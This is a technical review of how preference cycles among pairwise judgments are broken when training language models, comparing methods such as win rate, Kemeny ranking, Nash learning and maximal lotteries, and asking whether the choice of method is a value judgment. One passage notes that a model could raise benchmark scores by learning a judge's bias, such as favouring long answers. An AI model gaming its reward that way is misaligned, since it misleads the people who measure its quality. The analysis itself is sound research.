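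The results for the detailed prompt also show how uncertain the scores are. The later version of the paper reports them twice, in the main comparison and in the test of different prompts. Win rate scores 51.6 in one table and 50.6 in the other, while Topological Consensus Rewards scores 52.9 and 51.8. Its lead is similar in both, but each method's score changes between the tables by about as much as the two methods differ from each other, even though the setup appears to be the same. The October 2025 version, by contrast, reports identical scores for the new method in its main results and its test of cycle removal, for coding, mathematics, writing and overall, although it says the two used different prompts.

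The new method also beat win rate with each of three judges, by an average of 1.30 points. Its lead was largest with the weaker Qwen3-14B judge, at 2.27 points, and averaged about 0.8 with the other two. The earlier version of the paper lists the model trained in this test as Qwen3-14B with GRPO, but the later version lists it as Qwen3-8B with GSPO.

The best evidence for a real advantage is that the method beat win rate on Arena-Hard with every prompt, judge and group size. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern if the tests were independent, but some may share training runs. The October 2025 version also compares the method only with win rate and Elo in its tests of prompts. If win rate gave no credit for ties, better treatment of ties could explain a consistent lead even if cycle removal did not help, although the small lead with the tie-friendly prompt counts against that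 explanation. Repeating the tests with HodgeRank as the baseline would separate the effect of cycle removal from the effect of how ties are treated.

### Judges trained on cleaned data

Yu and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistent comparisons from the training data produces a better judge. They took responses from 14 language models to the questions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared every pair in both orders, which gave 146,510 comparisons. The ELSPR filter kept 119,325 of them, or 81%. The researchers fine-tuned judges on the data and tested them on responses from seven other models.

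Cleaning the data made the judge more consistent, reducing the share of responses caught in loops from 64.28% to 50.50%. Order-dependent verdicts inflate this measure.

The new judge's agreement with people rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. If the test used the same set of about 2,500 human-annotated comparisons as the researchers' test of Qwen2.5-Max, the gain amounts to about 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-Max, the new judge's teacher, agreed with people 68.9% of the time, although 67.96% of the responses it judged belonged to loops. The new judge, trained on cleaned data, was far more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max but agreed with people slightly less often. Consistency was a poor guide to human agreement here, as it was to accuracy in the earlier calculation of error rates.

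In the conference version, published in March 2026, Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts matched human judgments in 51.2% of the comparisons the filter discarded and 80.6% of those it kept. This supports the view that many discarded verdicts were unreliable. But about half of the discarded verdicts matched human judgments, so the filter also removed a lot of good data.

Human annotators agreed with one another on only 34.4% of the discarded comparisons, compared with 52.6% of the rest. Some of these disagreements must come from responses that were nearly equal in quality, and discarding those comparisons does little harm. Others may come from people who wanted different things from an answer. In those cases the filter removes examples of real disagreement, and the judge is trained on data in which people agree more than they actually do. The agreement figures don't show how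 common each case is.

Yu and colleagues didn't use the judge to train an assistant, so its effect on an assistant's answers is unknown.

### Copying the top response

In an older experiment, Hu and colleagues trained assistants to copy the response that GED ranked first. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions, and had Qwen1.5-14B write eight responses to each. They fine-tuned two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on one response per prompt, which GED chose using three small judges. For comparison, they also trained the models on a random response, the longest response, or the response chosen by ContraSolver, which also looks for contradictory preferences but used a single large judge.

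A reward model scored the results on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Response copied | Llama-2, harmlessness | Llama-2, helpfulness | Mistral, harmlessness | Mistral, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.67 | 63.53 | 61.59 | 62.63 |
| Random | 69.38 | 65.06 | 59.15 | 62.02 |
| Longest | 69.65 | 65.65 | 61.81 | 62.76 |
| ContraSolver's choice | 69.57 | 65.69 | 61.48 | 62.64 |
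| GED's choice | 69.71 | 66.33 | 61.96 | 63.34 |

The helpfulness figures are averages over three sets of prompts. GED scored highest in every column, but copying the longest response came close. On Llama-2, GED raised helpfulness by 2.8 points and choosing the longest response raised it by 2.1. Two of the averages that Hu and colleagues print for Mistral are also half a point too high. The individual scores average 63.00 for GED and 62.35 for ContraSolver over all four sets, not 63.50 and 62.85. With this correction, ContraSolver did slightly worse than choosing the longest response and no better than the untrained model.

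Hu and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned Llama-2 models with the original on four sets of instructions. The conference version reports that the model trained on GED's choices won 53.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, 60.8% on LIMA, 65.9% on Koala and 52.5% on Self-Instruct. The model trained on the longest responses won 50.0%, 59.2%, 64.0% and 50.6%, respectively. GED led by 1.6 to 3.5 points on all four sets, but GED used three judges, so its lead may come from using more judges rather than from removing cycles. The fine-tuning experiments don't include a run with the same three judges and no cycle removal.

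Hu and colleagues compared results with and without cycle removal in a test that involved no training, in which the judges picked the best of ten answers from Qwen2-72B. Across five benchmarks, the chosen answers scored an average of 54.87 without cycle removal and 56.05 with it. The conference version of the paper reports 56.98 with cycle removal and the same score as before without it. However, the comparison may have been unfair to the method without cycle removal. If the software still ranked responses by their number of descendants, all the responses in a loop would tie, and the software would choose among them by their labels.

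### Helpfulness, caution and length

Only the fine-tuning results here include separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. On Llama-2, every selection method raised helpfulness by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and none changed harmlessness by more than 0.3. On Mistral, copying random responses lowered harmlessness by 2.4 points, while the other methods changed it by less than 0.4. GED and ContraSolver differed in harmlessness by 0.14 and 0.48 points on the two models. This gives little reason to think that choosing between them made the models noticeably more or less harmful, but neither comparison isolates cycle-breaking.

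The experiments by Liu, Zhang and colleagues provide even less evidence about caution. A safety-first prompt could have led to a model that refuses more requests, but Arena-Hard measures only how often GPT-4.1 prefers the model's answers. The benchmark scores also don't show whether different reward methods led to longer answers, more flattery or less willingness to admit uncertainty. AI judges scored all three benchmarks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet judging WritingBench. If the judges share a bias with Qwen3-32B, such as favoring long answers, a model could improve its scores by learning that bias.

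The training experiments also didn't compare what different groups of people thought of the resulting models. Two methods could have similar average scores even if experts strongly preferred one and beginners the other. Researchers could easily study this by giving the trained models the same new prompts, counting refusals and words, checking whether the models correct a user's false claims, and asking people with different needs to compare the answers.

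## How does the effect build up over training, and can training keep the cycle?

The examples so far scored one group of responses at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes those responses itself, so every update changes what appears in the next group. When preferences form a cycle, the mix of responses in a group can determine which response training encourages.

### Copies in a group

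Take the loop of A, B and D, where A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. If the model writes one of each, every advantage is zero. Suppose it writes D twice and the two copies tie:

| Response | Wins | Losses | Net wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1.41 |
| B | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1.41 |
| Each copy of D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training now favours B, because B beats the most common type of response. In general, if the other n − 1 responses in a group are random samples from the model, then

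expected net wins of y = (n − 1) · (chance that y beats a sample − chance that it loses to one)

Net wins therefore measure how well a response does against what the model currently tends to write. As B spreads, A gains, because A beats B. A's spread then helps D, and D's spread helps B again.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model's scores depend on which model wrote the responses in the comparisons used to fit it. Once the reward model is fitted, its scores don't change, so training keeps pushing towards the same response until someone collects new comparisons.

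### Going round the cycle

With very small updates, the shares of A, B and D would circle forever. From a start of 25% A, 25% B and 50% D, each type would in turn peak at 50% and later fall to about 19%. Larger updates make the shares spiral outwards. In the table, each round multiplies a type's share by exp(chance of winning − chance of losing) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

| Round | A | B | D |
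|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 18% | 61% | 21% |
| 9 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| 14 | 7% | 7% | 87% |

In an even cycle the three rewards add up to zero, so the multiplication leaves the product of the three shares unchanged. The rescaling then divides every share by the average multiplier, which is never below 1, so the product can only stay the same or shrink. The product is largest when the shares are equal, which is why they spiral away from equality.

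By round 14, about three quarters of groups of four would contain no B, the only response that beats D. A real model might stop writing B altogether. B could then no longer earn a reward, and D would take over. Which response survives would depend on chance and on when training stopped.

### What self-play theory proves

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study training of this kind as self-play, in which a model competes against its own samples. For a language model, their update is

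π(t+1)(y) ∝ π(t)(y) · exp(η · average of P(y, y′) over samples y′ from the current model)

Here π(t)(y) is the probability of response y in round t, η is the step size, and P runs from 1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss. The table above uses this formula with η = 1.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the models from all rounds approaches a minimax winner, a mixture that no response beats more than half the time. For an even three-way cycle, that mixture gives each response one third. The step size has to suit the planned number of rounds, and the guarantee improves slowly as rounds are added. With three options, the bound guarantees that no response beats the average more than 55% of the time only after about 7,000 rounds. The average converges faster when one response clearly beats all the others.

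One of their experiments shows how different the average can be from the current model. A simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and each final position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. During training, the robot's final position kept moving round the circle. The average covered the whole circle, but a model saved at any one point would go to only part of it. Developers normally release one model, and even the practical version of the researchers' algorithm returns the single model that does best on validation data.

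Swamy and colleagues didn't test their method on language models, but *REBEL* (2024) explains how to apply it to them. Each answer's reward is its win rate against other samples from the current model. The win-rate baseline of Liu, Zhang and colleagues did nearly the same, but it used GRPO, which also rescales the rewards.

The claim that large models go round preference cycles is still only an inference. The basic proofs assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, but a neural network shares its parameters across all prompts. A run may also visit a prompt too few times for any cycling to show. Many training methods dampen cycling by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to practice by proving that the final model from a simple self-play method converges even when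 the policy has shared parameters, but it also finds a possible instability and adds a step to control it.

### What deleting a verdict does

If the software deleted D's win over A in every group, A would beat B and tie with D, so no response could beat A. Training on net wins, starting from equal shares and using small updates, would end with about 87% A, 13% D and no B. If the rewards instead came from the order A, B, D, A would also beat D, and its share would rise to 100%.

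This collapse requires the software to delete the same verdict every time. That could happen if a developer cleaned a stored dataset before fitting a preference model, or if a tie-breaking rule always favoured one kind of response. An exact search on fresh groups doesn't always delete the same verdict, because copies of a response change which deletion removes the fewest verdicts. With A, B and two copies of D, it deletes A's single win over B, and the advantages stay exactly as they were. The same is true of every group of four made up of these three types.

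In larger groups, deletion can speed up the chase. Suppose a group contains four copies of A, three of B and one of D. Breaking the cycles with the fewest deletions means removing B's three wins over D, which raises D's advantage from 0.43 to 1.26. Training already encouraged D, which beats A, the most common response, and deletion makes that encouragement about three times as strong.

C's influence, which put A first under Kemeny's method, should fade. B does at least as well as C against every opponent, so self-play makes C steadily rarer compared with B.

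### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Some methods aim for the mixture directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, a preference model takes two responses and estimates the chance that the first is better. Training then looks for

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that a response from model π beats one from a rival model π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which is the same mixture as the minimax winner. For a three-way cycle, the shares follow a simple rule:

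share of A : share of B : share of D = margin of B over D : margin of D over A : margin of A over B

In the running example, A, B and D each get one third and C gets nothing. Removing C leaves these shares the same, and adding copies of D only splits D's third among the copies. Both changes affected the other responses under Kemeny's method, win counts and Rank Centrality.

Munos and colleagues show that the Nash mixture can be much steadier than a reward model. In their example, three types of rater produce a three-way cycle. If one type is one percentage point below a third of the population, a reward model trained to the limit always picks the same response, while the Nash mixture picks the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

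Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, connect Nash learning to a voting method from the 1960s. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities π for which

πᵀMπ′ ≥ 0 for every other set of probabilities π′

where each entry of M is the number of voters who prefer one option to another minus the number with the opposite preference. They prove that Nash learning produces this lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

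They tested the idea by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. When the voters' preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, self-play produced each colour about 33% of the time, while training with a reward model produced green every time. In the five-vote example from the section on Kemeny's method, with colours as the options, self-play led to the Condorcet winner and training with a reward model led to the option with the highest Borda count. These tests confirm the theory in a very simple setting, with one prompt and three one-word answers.

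Swamy and colleagues note that if two groups of raters agree on a random minimax mixture, combining the groups leaves the mixture unchanged. Young and Levenglick proved that methods that pick a single winner cannot guarantee this.

The main drawback is inconsistency, because a user who asks the same question twice may get a cautious answer once and a bold one the next time. If D were a refusal, a user could keep asking, since the chance of three refusals in a row is only 4%. Training is also harder. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, compares the model with a blend of itself and its starting version. Their proof that the final model converges applies only when training can set each response's probability separately. Koriyama and Liang also point out that sampling exactly from such a blend is difficult.

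### Adding a cyclic term to the score

A preference model that reads two responses together can represent cycles, but it has to read every pair. The General Preference Model, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reads each response once and turns it into a vector v. The score of i against j is

s(i, j) = ⟨R v(i), v(j)⟩

where R rotates vectors by a quarter turn. In two dimensions, the score is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j, so a response beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead. Three vectors of length one, spaced evenly round a circle, form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. Training on average scores then gives none of the three an advantage when they are equally common, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the average model approaches equilibrium.

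On four datasets built to contain cycles between criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, the model predicted 100% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50–63% for Bradley-Terry. On RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, it scored 82.29 to Bradley-Terry's 74.85 when built on a small language model, and 91.90 to 90.56 on a larger one.

The effect on a trained assistant was less clearly good. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B for three rounds with two self-play methods, SPPO and their own GPO. GPT-4-turbo then compared the answers with its own. In each cell, the Bradley-Terry result comes first and the General Preference Model's second:

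| Preference model size and training method | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12, 45.61 | 40.01, 36.06 | 2,136, 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20, 48.25 | 42.21, 37.74 | 2,151, 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92, 41.64 | 42.55, 39.45 | 1,948, 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56, 41.54 | 40.37, 38.98 | 1,969, 3,249 |

The General Preference Model won more comparisons in all four settings, but it also made the answers longer, and it lost all four once the benchmark corrected for length. These results show that a more expressive preference model can still teach an assistant to be wordy. They don't show that representing cycles made the answers longer, because a preference for length doesn't form a cycle.

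Huang and colleagues identify a geometric limitation. In two dimensions, the responses in a cycle must spread all the way round the circle, so no other response can have all of them within half a turn ahead. The model therefore can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, the one compared with Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2 earlier, solves this by adding an ordinary reward:

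s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

The last term is the cyclic part, and the matrix W makes it change sign when i and j swap places. This term is bounded, so a response with a high enough reward beats every response in the cycle. If the rewards are equal, the cycle remains and the equilibrium is again a mixture.

The training method starts close to a plain ranking and gradually adds the cyclic part. In round t, it multiplies the reward difference by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − λ/√t. With λ = 1, as in the main experiments, the cyclic term gets no weight in round 1, 29% of its full weight in round 2 and 42% in round 3. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.00% to 44.75%. On Arena-Hard, the resulting assistant scored 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for one trained with a Bradley-Terry model. These best results are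 weak evidence for the value of keeping cycles, because the method gave the cyclic term less than half its full weight in all three rounds.

### Answering in turn

Stackelberg learning, from Pásztor and colleagues, replaces the two simultaneous players with a Leader, which answers first, and a Follower, which sees that answer and tries to beat it:

max over Leaders π of min over Followers ω of the average chance that y beats y′

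where y comes from π, and y′ comes from ω after it has seen y. In a three-way cycle, the Follower replaces A with D, D with B, and B with A. The Leader picks the response with the narrowest defeat. If one defeat is narrower than the other two, Kemeny's method ranks the same response first, because it overrides the verdict with the smallest margin. The Leader therefore breaks the cycle, while the Follower keeps it available to users who ask for another answer.

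This helps a user with a clear favourite. With an even mixture, the chance of seeing that favourite is 56% after two tries and 70% after three. With a Leader and Follower, it is 67% after two and 100% after three. However, "better" here only means better than the previous response, since three improvements in a row lead back to the original answer.

Pásztor and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both roles. According to the preference model, the Follower's answers beat the untrained model's 80% of the time and a Nash-trained model's 59% of the time, while the Leader's first answers only tied with the Nash-trained model's. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.57%, compared with 35.04% for the Leader. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the Follower scored 61.92% and the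 Leader 71.71%. Each improved answer also requires a second round of writing. The theoretical guarantee again covers only the average of the models.

Koriyama and Liang's Markov chain method also moves from one answer to a better one, but it does so at random:

P(next answer is y, given current answer x) ∝ μ(y) · exp(U(x, y))

Here μ is the starting model and U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. The training target is the long-run shares of this walk. With equal starting shares, an even three-way cycle gives one third to each response. If U is the share of votes for y minus one half, the running example gives B 28%, A 26%, D 24% and C 22%. C keeps a substantial share because the method keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

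When cycles are weak, the walk provably settles quickly. Its first step then closely matches training on a reward equal to each response's average preference, and its second step adds most of the correction for cycles. Nash learning with a similar penalty for leaving the starting model gives nearly the same result, so the choice between these methods may matter little if real preferences contain only weak cycles. The evidence consists of proofs and a simulation with 20 outcomes. Using the method on a language model would require a second component that can rewrite any answer with the right probabilities.

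### Whom a mixture satisfies

A mixture's shares favour some people over others, even though it may look neutral because it doesn't pick a winner. Suppose that 45% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 20% rank them Z, X, Y. The Nash mixture gives X 60%, Y 10% and Z 30%. The second-largest group gets its favourite least often, and the smallest group gets its favourite 30% of the time despite being only 20% of raters.

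*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises Nash learning for this lack of proportionality. With only two responses, a majority of 50.1% gets its choice every time, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result. The paper also notes that maximal lotteries fail monotonicity, meaning that extra support for a response can reduce its share. For example, if A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, all by 5–4, each response gets one third. If D's win over A grows to 9–0, D's share falls to 9%, while B's rises to 82%.

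A proportional alternative is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and returns that person's favourite. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would give shares of 45%, 35% and 20%. Pairwise votes don't contain enough information to calculate these shares in general. For example, every pair is tied if half the raters rank X, Y, Z and half rank Z, Y, X, and also if half rank Y, X, Z and half rank Z, X, Y. But Y is nobody's favourite in the first case and half the raters' favourite in the second.

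Kim and colleagues instead work out which population shares are compatible with the votes and choose probabilities that give each group some representation. An adjustable setting shifts the result towards the Condorcet winner when there is one. A developer who uses this method must therefore decide how to weigh proportional representation against majority support.

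## Is the choice of algorithm a hidden value judgment?

Choosing a cycle-breaking algorithm is mainly a statistical decision when cycles come from random errors, but it is a value judgment when they come from conflicting criteria or disagreement among raters. Developers often publish the rule they use, so the choice isn't exactly hidden, but the reasons they give mostly concern cost and the quality of the training signal.

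Under one test from the philosophy of technology, an algorithm is value-laden if designers with different values would have a rational reason to design it differently, or to pick another algorithm for the same task. Software that sorts words alphabetically isn't value-laden, because there is only one correct output. Software that counts diseased cells in a medical image is value-laden, because its designer has to set a threshold for calling a cell diseased. A lower threshold misses fewer sick patients but alarms more healthy ones, so two designers who agree on every fact about the images could still choose different thresholds.

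The test applies to the algorithm, not to its output. If a developer specifies exactly how to weigh accuracy against harmlessness, the ranking software only follows that instruction, and the programmer's own values make no difference. But cycle-breaking algorithms usually run without such an instruction.

### Random errors

If the responses have a true order and the judge sometimes gets a pair wrong, developers with different values can still agree on the goal of recovering that order. They can then run simulations to see which algorithm recovers it most often. Kemeny's maximum-likelihood argument relies on the same assumptions.

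Developers who accept the same votes and probabilities can still rank the responses differently, because they may disagree about how much each mistake matters. In the running example, if each vote is right 80% of the time, A is more likely than B to be the best response (51% against 36%, as calculated earlier). But A also has a 13% chance of being the worst of the four, while B's chance is below 1%. A developer who cares only about encouraging the best response should put A first, while one who thinks that encouraging the worst response does over 1.25 times as much harm as encouraging the best one does good should put B first.

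The statistical argument also needs an assumption about how likely each vote is to be wrong. In Condorcet's model, every vote has the same chance of being wrong, and the most likely order is A, B, C, D. In the Bradley-Terry model, errors are more common when the two responses are similar in quality, and fitting it to the same 18 votes gives B, A, D, C. Researchers could test which assumption is more accurate by measuring how a judge's error rate changes with the difference in quality.

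That test requires knowing which verdicts are errors. This is easy for a mathematics problem with one right answer. For an essay, someone must first decide what makes one better than another. A judge's preference for long answers, for example, is an error only if length shouldn't count.

### Conflicting criteria

When criteria conflict, the algorithm sets the trade-off between them. To see how, we can work out which explicit weighting of the criteria would have produced the same advantages. Suppose each criterion gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to the responses it ranks first to last. The developer then averages the points with weights h for helpfulness, a for accuracy and s for harmlessness, which add up to 1. In the running example, the scores are

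A = 3h + 2s

B = 2h + 3a + s

C = h + 2a

D = a + 3s

Since the weights add up to 1, the gaps simplify to

A − B = 1 − 4a

B − C = 1

C − D = 1 − 4s

The advantage formula keeps only the relative sizes of the gaps, so exactly one set of weights reproduces each method's advantages:

| Method | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Copeland score, net wins or HodgeRank | 50% | 25% | 25% |
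| Rank Centrality on verdicts, no smoothing | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Topological Consensus Rewards, A taken first | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, B and then C taken at the ties | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Kemeny order with evenly spaced rewards | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For this prompt, replacing Borda count with the Copeland score has the same effect as raising the weight of helpfulness from a third to a half. With Topological Consensus Rewards, breaking the ties differently changes the weight of accuracy from 12.5% to 62.5%. A developer who would object to one of these weightings has a reason to object to the algorithm that produces it, so the choice of algorithm meets the test.

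These weights apply only to this group of responses, however. Each algorithm has a rule for which criterion to override in a particular pattern of disagreement, but none has a built-in preference for helpfulness.

The effects would average out over many prompts if every criterion were equally likely to be in each position, but that may not be the case. If helpfulness and accuracy usually agree, they will outvote harmlessness in most pairs, even before any cycle-breaking. Kemeny's method then tends to return an order close to theirs. A criterion that often conflicts with the others can therefore lose regularly, even under a method that treats all criteria alike.

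### Disagreeing raters

If the three rankings came from three equal groups of users, the weights in the table would be each group's share of the influence on training. Under the Copeland score, one third of the users would have half the influence.

The conflict is easier to see with two responses and no cycle. Suppose 60% of users prefer X and 40% prefer Y. A model that always gives X satisfies 60% of users. A model that gives X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but users who prefer Y get it 40% of the time instead of never. More data on which response users prefer wouldn't settle which model is better.

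Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't avoid such decisions by telling an AI system to follow society's views. Society has no single view until someone decides whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. In training on comparisons, they correspond roughly to choosing the raters, writing their instructions, and choosing the algorithm. Designers can't leave them to the AI system, because the decisions determine how it would work out an answer.

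Baum considers breaking an example three-way preference cycle by the strength of people's preferences. This requires a way to compare strength between people, but some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is never acceptable and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, their preferences conflict and both are infinitely strong.

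Baum also describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene, because the people who wrote most often had the most influence. A reward model fitted to every vote has a similar weakness if a few raters supply most of the comparisons.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion (the two Baums are different people). They call aggregation "not a morally neutral technical step" and distinguish between combining values, combining uncertain possibilities, and combining people's views. These roughly match conflicting criteria, random errors and disagreeing raters, which a cycle-breaking algorithm treats alike.

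A cycle-breaking algorithm compares responses but cannot decide which ones are acceptable. If all four responses in a group are harmful, GRPO still gives the highest-ranked one a positive advantage unless all four tie. A developer who thinks some harms are never acceptable has to separately penalise responses that cause them.

### Choosing by axioms

A developer can make the value judgment explicit by choosing conditions that the algorithm must meet, which voting theorists call axioms. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of such conditions, should guide how developers combine diverse feedback. Baum and Slavkovik reply that this doesn't remove the need for moral commitments. The two positions are partly compatible, since developers who use the theory as a guide still have a choice to make.

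Kim and colleagues are unusually open about the value behind their method. One of their axioms requires that, for every response y,

(chance that the model gives y) / (share of people whose favourite is y) ≥ α

where α is above zero and can depend on the population. If α is 1, each group gets its favourite exactly in proportion to its size. A second axiom limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the group makes up a share w of the population, the chance of its favourite can't exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. With γ₁ = 1, a group of 10% can never push its favourite above 10%. With γ₁ = 0.5, the limit is 55%.

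Borda count and maximal lotteries provably violate both axioms. That is a reason to reject these methods only if one accepts the axioms, and proportionality is debatable because it counts only first choices. A response that everyone ranks second gets no credit under it, even if every other response is somebody's last choice.

Axioms can also conflict. Xiao and colleagues want a Condorcet winner to come first. In the 60–40 example, a model trained to always give the top-scoring response would therefore give X every time, but full proportionality requires it to give Y 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a further condition, group preference matching, meant to ensure fairness between subgroups. They show that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not satisfy this condition.

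The standard axioms also leave some decisions to the algorithm. Xiao and colleagues assume that no comparison ends in a tie and add that ties "can be resolved arbitrarily". Arbitrary tie-breaking would affect far more groups than cycles do.

### Reasons to think it matters little

The methods often push training in the same direction. In the running example, Borda count, the Copeland score, Rank Centrality and Topological Consensus Rewards with A taken first all encourage A and B and discourage C and D. They differ only in how strongly they do so. Groups like this one, where the methods differ most, may make up only about 2% of the total, and the measured differences between trained models are small enough to be due to chance.

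Other parts of the pipeline can have much larger effects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, describes three ways of controlling how long the model reasons before it answers. Rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced the reasoning to nothing. Penalizing both short and long reasoning cut its length by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers chose a one-sided penalty, which preserved answer quality as scored by the judge.

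The format in which a pipeline asks for verdicts also affects the rewards. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) compares three formats for an AI judge of generated images: a list of all the images, pairs shown in both orders, and separate ratings. In pilot training runs, rewards from lists correlated at 0.27–0.29 with an independent measure of image quality, compared with 0.42–0.47 for rewards from pairs. The list rewards correlated more strongly, at 0.44–0.48, with an image's position in the list. The correlation with position was zero for pairs and ratings.

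Even the design of the reward model affects which conflicts it can detect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies reward models that first reduce each response to a set of features. In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the votes. If the model uses only one of two features, the first and third responses have the same representation and must get the same score. The conflict then disappears from the data as the model represents it, although the raters disagree as much as before.

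With more features, a model can distinguish more responses, but there are also more cycles that no scores can fit. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's error is the sum of the error from responses it can't distinguish and the error from these cycles. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. They also cite Ge and colleagues (2024), who tested simple reward models against voting axioms, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who found that reweighting the Bradley-Terry fit can make it satisfy two of these axioms. A developer can therefore change how a model resolves disagreement without adding a separate cycle-breaking step.

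Political scientists have had a similar debate about elections. William Riker claimed in 1982 that an election result is meaningless, in the sense that it doesn't express what the voters want, if different reasonable methods can produce different winners from the same votes. Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that cycles are rare in real politics and that reasonable methods usually agree, because people's preferences have a lot in common.

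Riker's point applies to the running example, where the response that the criteria favour depends on the method. Mackie's applies to most training groups, in which one response beats all the others and every method that starts from the majority verdicts puts it first. Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove bad leaders. Similarly, a developer using any algorithm can test the trained model and discard it if it behaves badly.

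A rate that is low on average can still be high for some prompts. If the 2% of groups that resemble the running example all came from one tenth of the prompts, such as questions about medicine or computer security, they would make up 20% of the groups for those prompts. People with different values are also most likely to disagree about how cautious a model should be on these prompts.

### What developers disclose

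NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses ring comparisons on groups of 16 responses. In each comparison, the judge gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's basic reward is the average of the helpfulness scores from its two comparisons. The software doesn't count wins, so cycles among the verdicts need no separate treatment.

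The ranking score matters only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. The software then changes them as follows:

first response: score + (3.5 − ranking score)

second response: score + (ranking score − 3.5)

Since the ranking score is a whole number, this rule breaks every tie. Two responses that both scored 4 are then one, three or five points apart. Five points is more than the largest possible gap between two unequal scores. A judge that gives equal helpfulness scores will probably give a ranking score near the middle, so a five-point gap may be rare.

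NVIDIA says it uses the ring because it needs 16 comparisons instead of 120, and because each response appears once in each position, which reduces the effect of response order. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* returns to comparing all pairs to improve the training signal, and combines the scores in the same way.

Averaging helpfulness scores moves the value judgment to the judge that produces them. Each score must already combine accuracy, clarity and other qualities, in a way the judge learned from human ratings. NVIDIA names the datasets, so an outsider can at least look there for the trade-off between these qualities.

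The preference for short responses is explicit. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the shortest response in a group can score up to one point more than the longest, half for the length of its reasoning and half for the length of its answer. A response whose basic reward is in about the top fifth of the group can earn another point if its reasoning and answer are both the shortest. Brevity can therefore be worth two points, when the best and worst helpfulness scores are four points apart. NVIDIA reports that responses became 30% less wordy without losing accuracy.

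*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* also uses a ring of 16 and gives the same two reasons. Its third reason is that the judge must always rank one response above the other, so no group ends up with equal rewards and nothing to learn from. But when two responses are equally good, the verdict is arbitrary, and GRPO can still turn it into a full-sized advantage. In the experiments by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the judge prompt that allowed more ties led to better models.

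*SERL* (2025) trains a model both to write responses and to judge them. A response's reward is its win rate against the others, which the paper describes as a clear and direct measure of quality. The judge is rewarded when its verdict on a pair agrees with the overall ranking. In the running example, D's win over A would be the only verdict that directly contradicts a ranking by wins, so training would discourage the judge from preferring D to A. The scoring rule would then shape later verdicts as well as combine current ones, and cycles could become rarer because the judge had learned not to give verdicts that conflict with the ranking.

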